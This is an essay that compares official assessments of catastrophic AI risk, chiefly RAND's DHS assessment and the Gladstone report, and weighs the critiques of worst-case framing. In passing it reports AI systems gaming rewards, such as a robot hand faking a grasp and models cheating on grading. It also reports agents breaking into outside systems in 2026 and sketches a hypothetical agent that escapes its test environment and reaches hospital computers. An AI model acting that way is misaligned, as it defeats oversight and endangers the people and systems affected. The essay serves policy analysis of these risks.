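DHS gave the work to a research centre that RAND runs for it. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) covers AI and the five threats that Congress had named, and treats engineered diseases as part of the pandemic risk. Its results, too, do not necessarily reflect the department's opinion or policy. RAND announced the assessment in a newsletter, *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024), on 31 October 2024, ten months after the legal deadline for the report to Congress.

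One of RAND's measures of a global catastrophe, taken from a paper for the United Nations, is more than 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage. That death toll is 10,000 times the minimum for the top band of the British register. RAND also considered damage to ecosystems, the collapse of governments or economies, and the loss of human capabilities such as control over one's surroundings, so an event could count as a catastrophe even if it killed relatively few people.

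### AI beside five other hazards

For every hazard, Willis and colleagues asked what causes the risk, how likely and severe it is, how good the evidence is, whether the risk will change within a decade, and what people could do about it. The table gives their main answers.

| Hazard | Worst consequences | Likelihood | Evidence | Next decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Hundreds of millions of direct deaths, billions of indirect ones; possible extinction | Estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Good on direct effects, weaker on indirect ones | Increasing |
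| Severe pandemic | Mass illness and death; economic and social disruption | No single figure | Strong for natural outbreaks, weak for laboratory accidents and engineered diseases | Increasing |
| Climate change | Deaths, disruption and damaged ecosystems | Under 1% for warming above 4°C | Good for the near term, weaker for later decades | Increasing |
| Asteroid or comet | Global devastation; possible extinction | About once in 10 million years for an object 3 km wide | Geological records and astronomy | Constant or decreasing |
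| Supervolcano | Damaged ecosystems, then social instability | About once in 15,000 years | Clear that eruptions happen, weak on when and where | Constant |
| AI | Worse versions of other catastrophes; unstable societies; people lose power over decisions | "Deeply uncertain" | Little data and little rigorous modelling | Unclear |

The last entry is unclear because one of the assessment's tables lists the risk from AI as increasing, while the text describes the uncertainty as too large to judge the change with any confidence.

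RAND did not rank the hazards by probability, for two reasons. Some hazards have too little evidence for a reliable estimate, and the estimates that do exist mean different things. The geological record implies about a 0.2% chance of a supervolcanic eruption in 30 years. In a 2022 survey, the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would have an "extremely bad" long-run effect, such as extinction. These figures don't show that AI is 25 times as dangerous as a supervolcano, because the first comes from counting eruptions, the second comes from asking 559 people for their opinion, and the two cover different periods.

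This is a good reason not to rank the six hazards. But without a ranking, DHS has no way to decide how to divide its money among them, and informing that decision was one reason for assessing them together.

### Petrol on a fire

Willis and colleagues compared AI to petrol on a fire because, unlike an asteroid or a virus, it has no physical effect of its own. It causes a catastrophe only when a malicious person uses it or when it influences an important system in a way that nobody wanted.

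In the nuclear case, for example, they thought it unlikely that an AI system would launch a weapon by itself. They were more concerned that it might give a commander a false warning of incoming enemy missiles. AI could also help someone design a dangerous pathogen or chemical, though that person would still have to make it. In finance, they cited the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in one day in 2012 because of faulty software.

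They explained several ways a system can go wrong without malice. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a robot hand when a human observer thought it had grasped a ball. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, which looked the same to the observer. This is a specification failure, because the reward measured whether the hand appeared to grasp the ball instead of whether it did. Other systems fail when real conditions differ from their training data, and engineers may struggle to find the cause because they can't follow the system's reasoning.

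Much of the difference between the two reports is in how they classify risks. Suppose AI raises the chance of an engineered pandemic in the next decade from 2% to 3%. RAND would put the extra percentage point under pandemics, and Gladstone would put it under weaponisation. RAND's method avoids counting the same deaths twice, and it leaves the problem with health officials who already work on pandemics. But it also spreads AI's contribution across the other rows of the table, so the table doesn't show the total.

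The comparison with petrol is weaker for loss of control, because an agent that attacks a computer unprompted has started the fire itself.

### No compelling evidence for 30 years

RAND said there is "no compelling evidence" that an AI takeover could occur in the next 30 years. It called such scenarios thought exercises and asked what a highly capable system would have to do to cause a global catastrophe.

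That question is reasonable, and Gladstone's executive summary does not answer it in any detail. But the 30-year judgement is poorly supported. Its footnote cites an article about AI consciousness and a paper on whether the sudden appearance of new abilities in AI models is a mirage. The paper is relevant to how predictable progress is, but neither topic is enough to determine what AI will be able to do in 2054.

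Willis and colleagues warn elsewhere that low confidence does not mean low probability. They also considered the chance of a takeover over about 100 years unknowable, so a statement about three decades seems to offer little reassurance.

For every hazard except AI, RAND listed ways to respond and recover, such as food stockpiles or evacuation plans. It considered this category inapplicable to AI because a catastrophe might unfold in too many undefined ways. But RAND's 2025 report on preparing for a loss of control did not depend on knowing every route to a disaster.

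### How method shaped the results

RAND's researchers worked from unclassified published literature, so their sources were easy to check. But research on AI can be out of date before it appears, and companies do not publish everything that goes wrong. To compare all six hazards, the researchers concentrated on direct effects. This works for an asteroid impact, but most of the harm from AI is indirect. Two members of the team covered AI in 16 pages.

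Gladstone, by contrast, heard about unpublished dangers but could not show how common they were. It was writing for a bureau that deals with weapons of mass destruction, which may help explain why it compared AI with such weapons so often.

The two reports therefore give very different figures. If the lowest of Gladstone's insider estimates, 4% a year, applied every year from 2024, the chance of at least one incident with global and irreversible effects by 2050 would be about 65%. RAND cited a study whose 80 participants gave a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2050. Different definitions probably explain some of the gap, but who was asked also matters. Only 32 of the 80 participants were AI experts, while Gladstone asked people at the companies building the most advanced systems.

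The reports also differ on when governments should act. RAND wanted governments to plan for a hazard once they had adequate evidence about it, which for AI means doing more research first. Harris and colleagues feared that ordinary policymaking would be too slow and wanted a wide margin of safety, though they admitted that some of their recommendations might be flawed. Neither position resolves the "evidence dilemma" described in the International AI Safety Report.

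### Headlines and reviews

Some news outlets presented Gladstone's views as the State Department's. The headline of WIOD's *State Dept* (2024), from a radio station's website, attributes the warning of an "extinction-level" threat to the department itself. TIME and CNN printed the disclaimer. In its statement to CNN, the White House pointed to President Biden's executive order on AI and urged Congress to pass legislation, but did not comment on the proposals.

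David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, found "a lot of hype" in the report but also many real threats, according to TheStreet's *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* (2024). *AI Safety Action Plan*, a first reaction posted on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, said the report looked "pretty great", based on reading the summary and skimming the rest.

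RAND's assessment was also misattributed. In *Global Existential Risks* (Pielke, 2024), the policy researcher Roger Pielke Jr. credited DHS with RAND's conclusions, some of which he considered important. A reader who saw only the headlines could have believed that one American department expected extinction and another had ruled it out.

### What followed

The State Department did not tell TIME whether its bureau had decided to monitor AI. Gladstone took its ideas to Congress instead, and in June 2024 it published a guide for legislators that again proposed licensing. In its press release, Gladstone quoted a former DHS adviser who praised the company's early briefings. Mark Beall, the report's third author, had left to start a political fund aimed at getting AI safety legislation passed by the end of that year.

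DHS adopted the less disputed half of Gladstone's argument. In its own June 2024 report, it warned that AI might help attackers plan and carry out chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI's Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024).

Besides an assessment, the 2022 law requires DHS and the emergency agency to write a strategy to protect civilians in a catastrophe and test it in a national exercise. The next report to Congress is due in December 2033, ten years after the first. That interval is reasonable for supervolcanoes but much too long for AI. The definitions were still in the U.S. Code's *Title 6, Domestic Security* in May 2026.

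RAND's way of describing AI also remains common in Washington. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists briefing for policymakers, says that AI worsens existing risks, including cyberattacks and the spread of weapons. The similarity does not show that RAND's assessment influenced the briefing.

### Voluntary access and export controls

The Trump administration rejected Gladstone's approach to open models. The *2025 AI Action Plan* leaves the decision to publish a model to its developer and says the government should create "a supportive environment for open models". The main concern is that other countries' models could become the global standard. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the plan also directs officials to check advanced Chinese models for alignment with the Communist Party's positions.

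In June 2026 an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before their release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 after a government request in June. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

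Gladstone had proposed something similar, including emergency powers to make a company halt its work. But it wanted Congress to create those powers, a specialised agency to use them, and companies to be able to sue if the government acted without good reason. It also wanted companies to need government permission before training a model. Access 30 days before release comes much later, and could not have prevented the 2026 incidents in which agents broke into outside systems, because those happened during testing or development.

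In early November, the Trump administration was refusing to release information on its AI testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026), so outsiders can't tell which worst cases officials now test for.

Some members of Congress use much stronger language than the executive order. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill has not become law. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026) reports that Casar's priority for the next Congress is a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI.

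## The dispute over worst-case framing

Critics make four main complaints about official scenarios in which AI causes a catastrophe: that they distract from harms already happening, help large companies, are speculative, and are too mild. Some of these complaints contradict each other, and the evidence for them is uneven. For example, researchers have tested the claim about distraction on members of the public but not on governments, where distraction would matter most.

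### Attention to present harms

The distraction argument is that officials, journalists and researchers have limited time, and if they spend it on imagined disasters, they may neglect people AI is already harming, such as job applicants rejected by biased software or women whose faces appear in fake pornography. In 2023 an editorial in the journal Nature, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and answers, urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The Lords committee made a milder version of the argument when it told ministers they had focused too narrowly on high-stakes safety.

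Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether alarming news has this effect on the public. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in writing quality.

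The existential headlines led participants to rate AI as more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows how the same headlines changed participants' ratings of present harms.

| Rating of present harms | Earlier experiment | June 2024 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them (1–5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
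| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen (1–10) | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi corrected their results for testing many hypotheses at once, after which only the rise of 0.18 was statistically significant. The fall of 0.42 would be consistent with distraction, and it narrowly missed significance, with an adjusted p-value of 0.051 against the usual limit of 0.05. But the fall did not recur in the larger experiment in June. Participants in June also thought present harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

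This is good evidence against a simple version of the distraction argument, in which people who hear about extinction stop caring about bias or job losses. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, goes further and concludes from the experiments that the claim about distraction "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

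Her caution is justified, because survey participants can rate two dangers highly without choosing between them, but a minister who assigns ten officials to one problem cannot also assign them to another. The participants also read five headlines on one occasion, whereas a government may spend years hearing about the same danger from advisers and campaigners. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, points out that the experiments leave open what happens to political agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

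Testing the argument on a government would require comparing the staff, money and parliamentary time that each kind of harm received before and after officials began to plan for a catastrophe. Nobody seems to have done this for Britain, and the available examples are mixed. In 2025 ministers decided that the AI Security Institute would not focus on bias. This clearly reduced attention to one present harm, but it does not show that catastrophe scenarios caused the decision. But the Joint Committee on Human Rights published its report on social harms in September 2026, when ministers were already alarmed about AI agents. Ifri (2024), a French institute for international relations, found that narratives about AI risk partly steer political debates over AI governance, so an effect on agendas is at least plausible.

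Dividing harms into present and future ones is also a problem. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage AI does now could make other threats to humanity worse. For instance, if disinformation weakens trust in public health advice, it will make a later pandemic harder to control. A scenario that traced such a harm to a severe outcome would give officials a reason to work on both.

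*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* discusses the Lords report and argues that neither apocalyptic scenarios nor the usual list of immediate harms describes the dangers to poorer countries well. It cites disinformation campaigns in Kenya that took place before LLMs were available. British officials understandably write scenarios about Britain, but a list of "present harms" can leave out as much as a list of catastrophes.

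Warning of human extinction may not even be an effective way to get attention. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction have not led to sustained public action. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. Officials who want public support for emergency planning would probably do better with a scenario about a hospital than with one about human extinction.

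### Rules that suit large companies

A strict rule can help a large company if its smaller rivals cannot afford to follow it. Suppose every AI developer had to spend £20 million a year on safety tests. That would be 0.2% of revenue for a company with revenue of £10 billion, but twice the revenue of one with £10 million. A frightening official scenario makes such a rule easier to justify, so the large company has a reason to promote the scenario.

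The Lords committee heard this kind of concern from Moez Draief of Mozilla.ai when it discussed open models, and Baroness Stowell later raised regulatory capture with ministers.

Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a professor, told French legislators that technology leaders warn about AI partly to sell something else (Sabatou, Chaize and Narassiguin, 2024, *ChatGPT, et après ?*). His example was Elon Musk, whose company Neuralink makes brain implants that are supposed to help people keep up with machines. Laurent Alexandre, an entrepreneur and essayist, told the same inquiry that Musk had supported a pause in AI research so that his own company, xAI, could catch up.

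These claims about motives do not show that the warnings are wrong. They are a reason to check the warnings against other sources, just as one might check a locksmith's burglary figures because locksmiths profit from people's fear of burglary.

Companies' behaviour also fits the accusation only in part. The Lords committee relied partly on submissions from Microsoft, Google and OpenAI when it concluded that catastrophes were less likely within three years. In 2024 OpenAI and Meta opposed SB 1047, a Californian bill, later vetoed by the governor, that would have imposed safety duties only on developers of models costing more than $100 million to train. If these companies had mainly wanted rules that only they could afford, one might have expected them to support some version of the bill.

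But SB 1047 would have placed its costs on the largest developers and spared most of their rivals. The capture argument is about rules that apply to everyone, and a company could consistently welcome such rules while opposing a bill like SB 1047. Regulating only a "handful of companies", as Lord Vallance promised in 2024, would have avoided most of the capture problem for the same reason.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They describe the opposite danger, in which companies capture regulators by keeping the rules light. A developer that slows down to make its systems safer bears the whole cost, while most of the benefit goes to other people. They argue that this tempts developers to press governments for weaker rules, or to offer self-regulation in place of binding ones.

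Companies can make a scenario look more or less dangerous because they hold much of the evidence. Officials cannot easily check a claim that a model is dangerous or safe if the developer decides what they may see or publish. For example, Anthropic redacted parts of METR's study of the company's research speed, though it gave a serious reason for doing so. A scenario would be more credible if officials stated which claims came from developers and whether anyone independent had confirmed them.

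### The French office's reasons for doubt

Sabatou, Chaize and Narassiguin's report for OPECST, the French parliament's office for assessing science and technology, is one of the clearest official statements against treating AI as a possible catastrophe. According to OPECST's *Examen du rapport « ChatGPT, et après ? »* (2024), both houses of parliament jointly requested the report, which is rare.

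Sabatou and colleagues' main argument is that several things would have to happen before an existential disaster. They consider AI that can do any human mental task possible but far from certain, and AI that surpasses people in everything less probable still, because it would have to come later. An existential disaster is the least probable of the three, because they treat it as a result of such superhuman AI.

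They also doubted that progress would continue. Developers had improved their models largely by using more data and computing power, but the report describes the idea that this will keep working as a conjecture, not a law. In November 2024, the press reported that OpenAI's next model was a much smaller improvement than earlier ones had been. Yann LeCun, then head of AI at Meta, told the legislators that existing systems lacked common sense, an understanding of time and the physical world, and the ability to plan complex tasks.

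A third reason is the source of the warnings. The legislators traced many of them to transhumanism, a movement to enhance human beings with technology, and described the most pessimistic claims as beliefs without a scientific basis. They were more respectful of Yoshua Bengio, who called himself "agnostic" about human-level AI and wanted precautions in case it arrived. Even so, they thought concrete problems, such as errors and security flaws, were a better basis for practical rules. Their first recommendation, in the official summary by Sabatou and colleagues, was that the Paris AI summit of February 2025 should drop an approach "exclusively" focused on risks.

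The argument about successive conditions is valid, but it only ranks the outcomes by likelihood. Suppose human-level AI has an 80% chance of arriving in some period, superhuman AI then has a 50% chance of following, and disaster then has a 10% chance. The overall chance of disaster is 4%, the lowest of the possible outcomes but still in the middle band of the British likelihood scale. With other assumptions, it could be one in a million. The legislators gave no figures, so readers cannot tell how likely they thought a disaster was.

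The expected slowdown has not come. OPECST's *Où va l'IA ?* (2026) records a follow-up hearing in April 2026 at which the office's president, Stéphane Piednoir, said that some developments were arriving faster than its members had imagined. Jean-Frédéric Gerbeau of Inria, the national computing research institute, said that in a year AI had gone from the level of a mathematics student to that of a researcher, and that some of his colleagues could now finish proofs in hours that would once have taken them weeks. This progress does not settle LeCun's doubts about the physical world, because a mathematical proof does not test whether a machine can find its way around a building.

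The report also discusses catastrophe almost entirely in terms of superhuman AI. It covers cyberattacks in another chapter, mostly as security advice for organisations that use AI. Neither chapter has a good place for an ordinary AI agent that disables several hospitals, which is the kind of event emergency planners most need to consider.

### Causal chains and probabilities

Critics can call worst-case scenarios speculative without predicting a slowdown or questioning anyone's motives. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make a careful version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because people, companies and laws adapt slowly even when inventions arrive quickly. They call a risk speculative when nobody knows whether its true probability is above zero. They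 consider a catastrophe caused by AI that pursues the wrong goals to be by far the most speculative of the dangers they discuss.

Engineers can estimate how often large dams burst because dams have burst before. Nobody has seen an AI system take power from people, so there is no record from which to calculate a probability, whether low or high. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer measures that make society more resilient whatever happens, and they oppose attempts to confine powerful AI to a few trusted developers. They argue that such restrictions would concentrate power and make the few remaining systems more dangerous points of failure.

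The argument that adoption is slow still has support. An official told the French hearing that 26% of small and medium-sized French companies used AI in 2025, though that share had doubled in a year. The break-ins of 2026 showed that agents can attack outsiders' computers when nobody intended it, which had been speculative until then. It is still uncertain whether such an event could grow into a catastrophe.

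Researchers who model risks accept much of the criticism. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, concedes that people usually describe these dangers vaguely, without showing how existing systems could lead to them. He proposes writing out each pathway from a hazard, through an event, to its consequences. For a biological attack, the hazard is a model that can help make a weapon, the event is the release of the agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. He does the same for other weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, sudden and gradual loss of control, environmental damage and conflict between states.

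Chin also classifies each danger by features such as whether anyone intends the harm and whether it comes from one system or from several that interact. These distinctions help in choosing a response. For example, checks on customers' identities might stop a terrorist from using a model but would do nothing about an agent that goes wrong while working for an honest customer.

This supplies the missing causal chain, but Chin deliberately leaves out probabilities. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to add them. Analysts can use an event tree, which starts from one failure and branches into its possible results. They can also use a fault tree, which starts from a disaster and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. They then estimate the chance of each step. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025)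 applies this approach to hacking.

In a hypothetical four-step scenario, an agent breaks out of its test environment, nobody notices for a day, it reaches hospital computers, and the hospitals' backups fail. If experts estimate the chance of each step at between 10% and 50%, assuming the earlier steps have happened, the chance of the whole sequence is between 0.01% (0.1⁴) and 6.25% (0.5⁴). On the British scale, this range runs from the lowest likelihood band to the second highest.

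A range that wide would not persuade a sceptic, but the calculation shows where better evidence would help. If tests proved that backups fail no more than 20% of the time, the upper limit would fall from 6.25% to 2.5%. The method also guards against judging the total risk by a single scenario, a mistake that favours the sceptics. Any scenario that depends on a long chain of events is improbable, but there may be many such scenarios. Ten independent routes to a catastrophe, each with a 1% chance, would give almost a 10% chance of at least one.

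Such models could also produce the warning indicators that the Lords committee asked for in 2024. The *Methodology* uses the term "key risk indicator" for a measurement of a system's behaviour that gives indirect evidence of risk. In *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models* (2024), Seth Baum used a similar idea without a full probability model. He compared the abilities that theorists thought an AI system would need to take over the world with those of existing language models. He found that the models fell well short and recommended watching for changes. Unlike a bare statement that the risk is remote, his list can be checked against newer models.

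The hardest steps in a catastrophic scenario remain a matter of opinion. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), based on a workshop of specialists, acknowledges that experts often dispute both the structure of these scenarios and the numbers used in them. A diagram can make a guess look like a measurement, so an official scenario would need to show which steps have happened, which have been tested by researchers, and which are only imagined.

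### Estimates above ten per cent

The last complaint is that official scenarios are too mild. Those who make it point out that a reasonable worst case is meant to be the worst plausible outcome, and that many experts find a catastrophe plausible. The Lords committee's near-term scenarios went no higher than "moderate", and the public register still has no entry for loss of control.

Saeri and colleagues provide the largest recent set of estimates. They surveyed 272 experts in 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. The experts answered anonymously, then saw the others' ratings and reasons and could revise their answers. For each of 24 kinds of AI risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to things such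 as democracy.

The experts thought 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of reaching that level if governments and companies carried on as before. They also considered a case with "pragmatic and cost-effective" safety measures. The table gives both estimates for the five risks with the highest average severity.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe with no new measures | With pragmatic measures |
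|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities in AI systems | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 5–10% |

These numbers are averages of personal beliefs, and there are several reasons to think they are too high. People who study AI risk are probably more worried about it than other AI specialists. The researchers invited 826 people, directly or through colleagues, but only 163 took part. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so as few as 34 people judged some risks. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme events than people with a record of accurate forecasting do. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of only 0.01–0.35% by 2030, though for much larger disasters, such as 800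 million deaths.

The definition of a catastrophe is also uneven, since it sets the thresholds at a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Even at only $1 million per life, a million deaths would amount to $1 trillion, ten times the financial threshold. An expert who gave a 20% chance of catastrophe might have been thinking of an expensive series of cyberattacks in which nobody died. Britain has about 3% of the world economy, so its share of a $100 billion loss would be a little over £2 billion, one level below "catastrophic" in the national register.

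The 18 estimates should not be combined either, because the categories overlap and one disaster could lead to another. An AI-designed weapon, for example, could count under both of the top two categories. Treating the risks as independent, with a 10% chance each, would give a misleading figure of about 85% for the chance of at least one catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about the combined chance and warn readers not to infer it.

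Even with all these discounts, the survey supports part of the complaint. If the experts had overestimated the probability of danger from AI capabilities a hundredfold, the corrected figure would be about 0.2% over five years, still far above the minimum that British officials set for their 2019 assessment. A planner who rejects the survey's numbers can therefore still want a scenario for a severe AI emergency.

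The survey contradicts the Lords committee less than it seems. If the 21.5% chance were spread evenly over five years, the chance over three would be about 13.5%. British intelligence analysts would call that "highly unlikely", which is compatible with the committee's "not likely". Much of the dispute is about whether a chance of that size should reassure anyone. Saeri and colleagues argue that most risk management systems would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe as intolerable.

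Some experts expect much worse. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI with human feedback, told a Toronto audience in November 2026 that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (November 2026). He is concerned that developers reward models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to cheat the grading.

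Models already exploit loopholes in tests, and this behavior is well documented. How a model would get from there to taking power from governments is much less clear, and "high risk" could mean 20% or 80%. Christiano's experience is a good reason to examine his argument closely, but an official could not put his warning into a risk register without the steps and the range of probabilities that critics of speculation ask for.

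### Complaints that conflict and scenarios that could answer them

The complaints about speculation and mildness conflict most directly. If nobody can defend a probability for an AI catastrophe, then the survey's 21.5% has little value, and so does the Lords committee's view that it is "almost certain" that no existential risk will materialise within three years. Critics who dismiss only the alarming estimates are using the uncertainty selectively, as are people who cite the survey as fact and ignore the forecasters' lower figures.

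There is a similar disagreement about companies. Ganascia and Alexandre suspected business leaders of exaggerating the danger, while Saeri and colleagues expect developers to resist rules that would reduce it. Both views can be right about different companies, or about the same company at different times, because a developer gains from a pause when it has fallen behind and from the freedom to release its next model when it is ahead.

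The objection that worst-case scenarios distract from harms such as fraud and bias conflicts with the objection that official scenarios are too mild only when work on the two kinds of risk competes for the same resources. The register already has 87 standalone risks, so adding a more severe scenario need not displace work on fraud or bias. The managers of a new institute with a fixed budget, however, have to choose between them.

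Better scenarios could answer some of these complaints more fully than others:

| Complaint | What a better scenario could include | What it could not settle |
|---|---|---|
| Distraction from present harms | A harm that already occurs, followed step by step to a severe outcome | How ministers divide staff and money |
| Help for large companies | The source of each claim, and who would pay for the proposed safeguards | Companies' control over unpublished evidence |
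| Speculation | The evidence for each step and a range for its likelihood | Steps that nobody has observed |
| Mildness | A severe version alongside the moderate one, each with its own likelihood | Which experts to believe about rare events |

Adding a severe version would also reduce the reliance on a single scenario, which the Covid-19 Inquiry criticised. But officials would have to give each version its own likelihood. If they attached the fairly high chance of a minor AI incident to a description of a catastrophe, they would risk the same confusion as the 2018 pandemic briefing.
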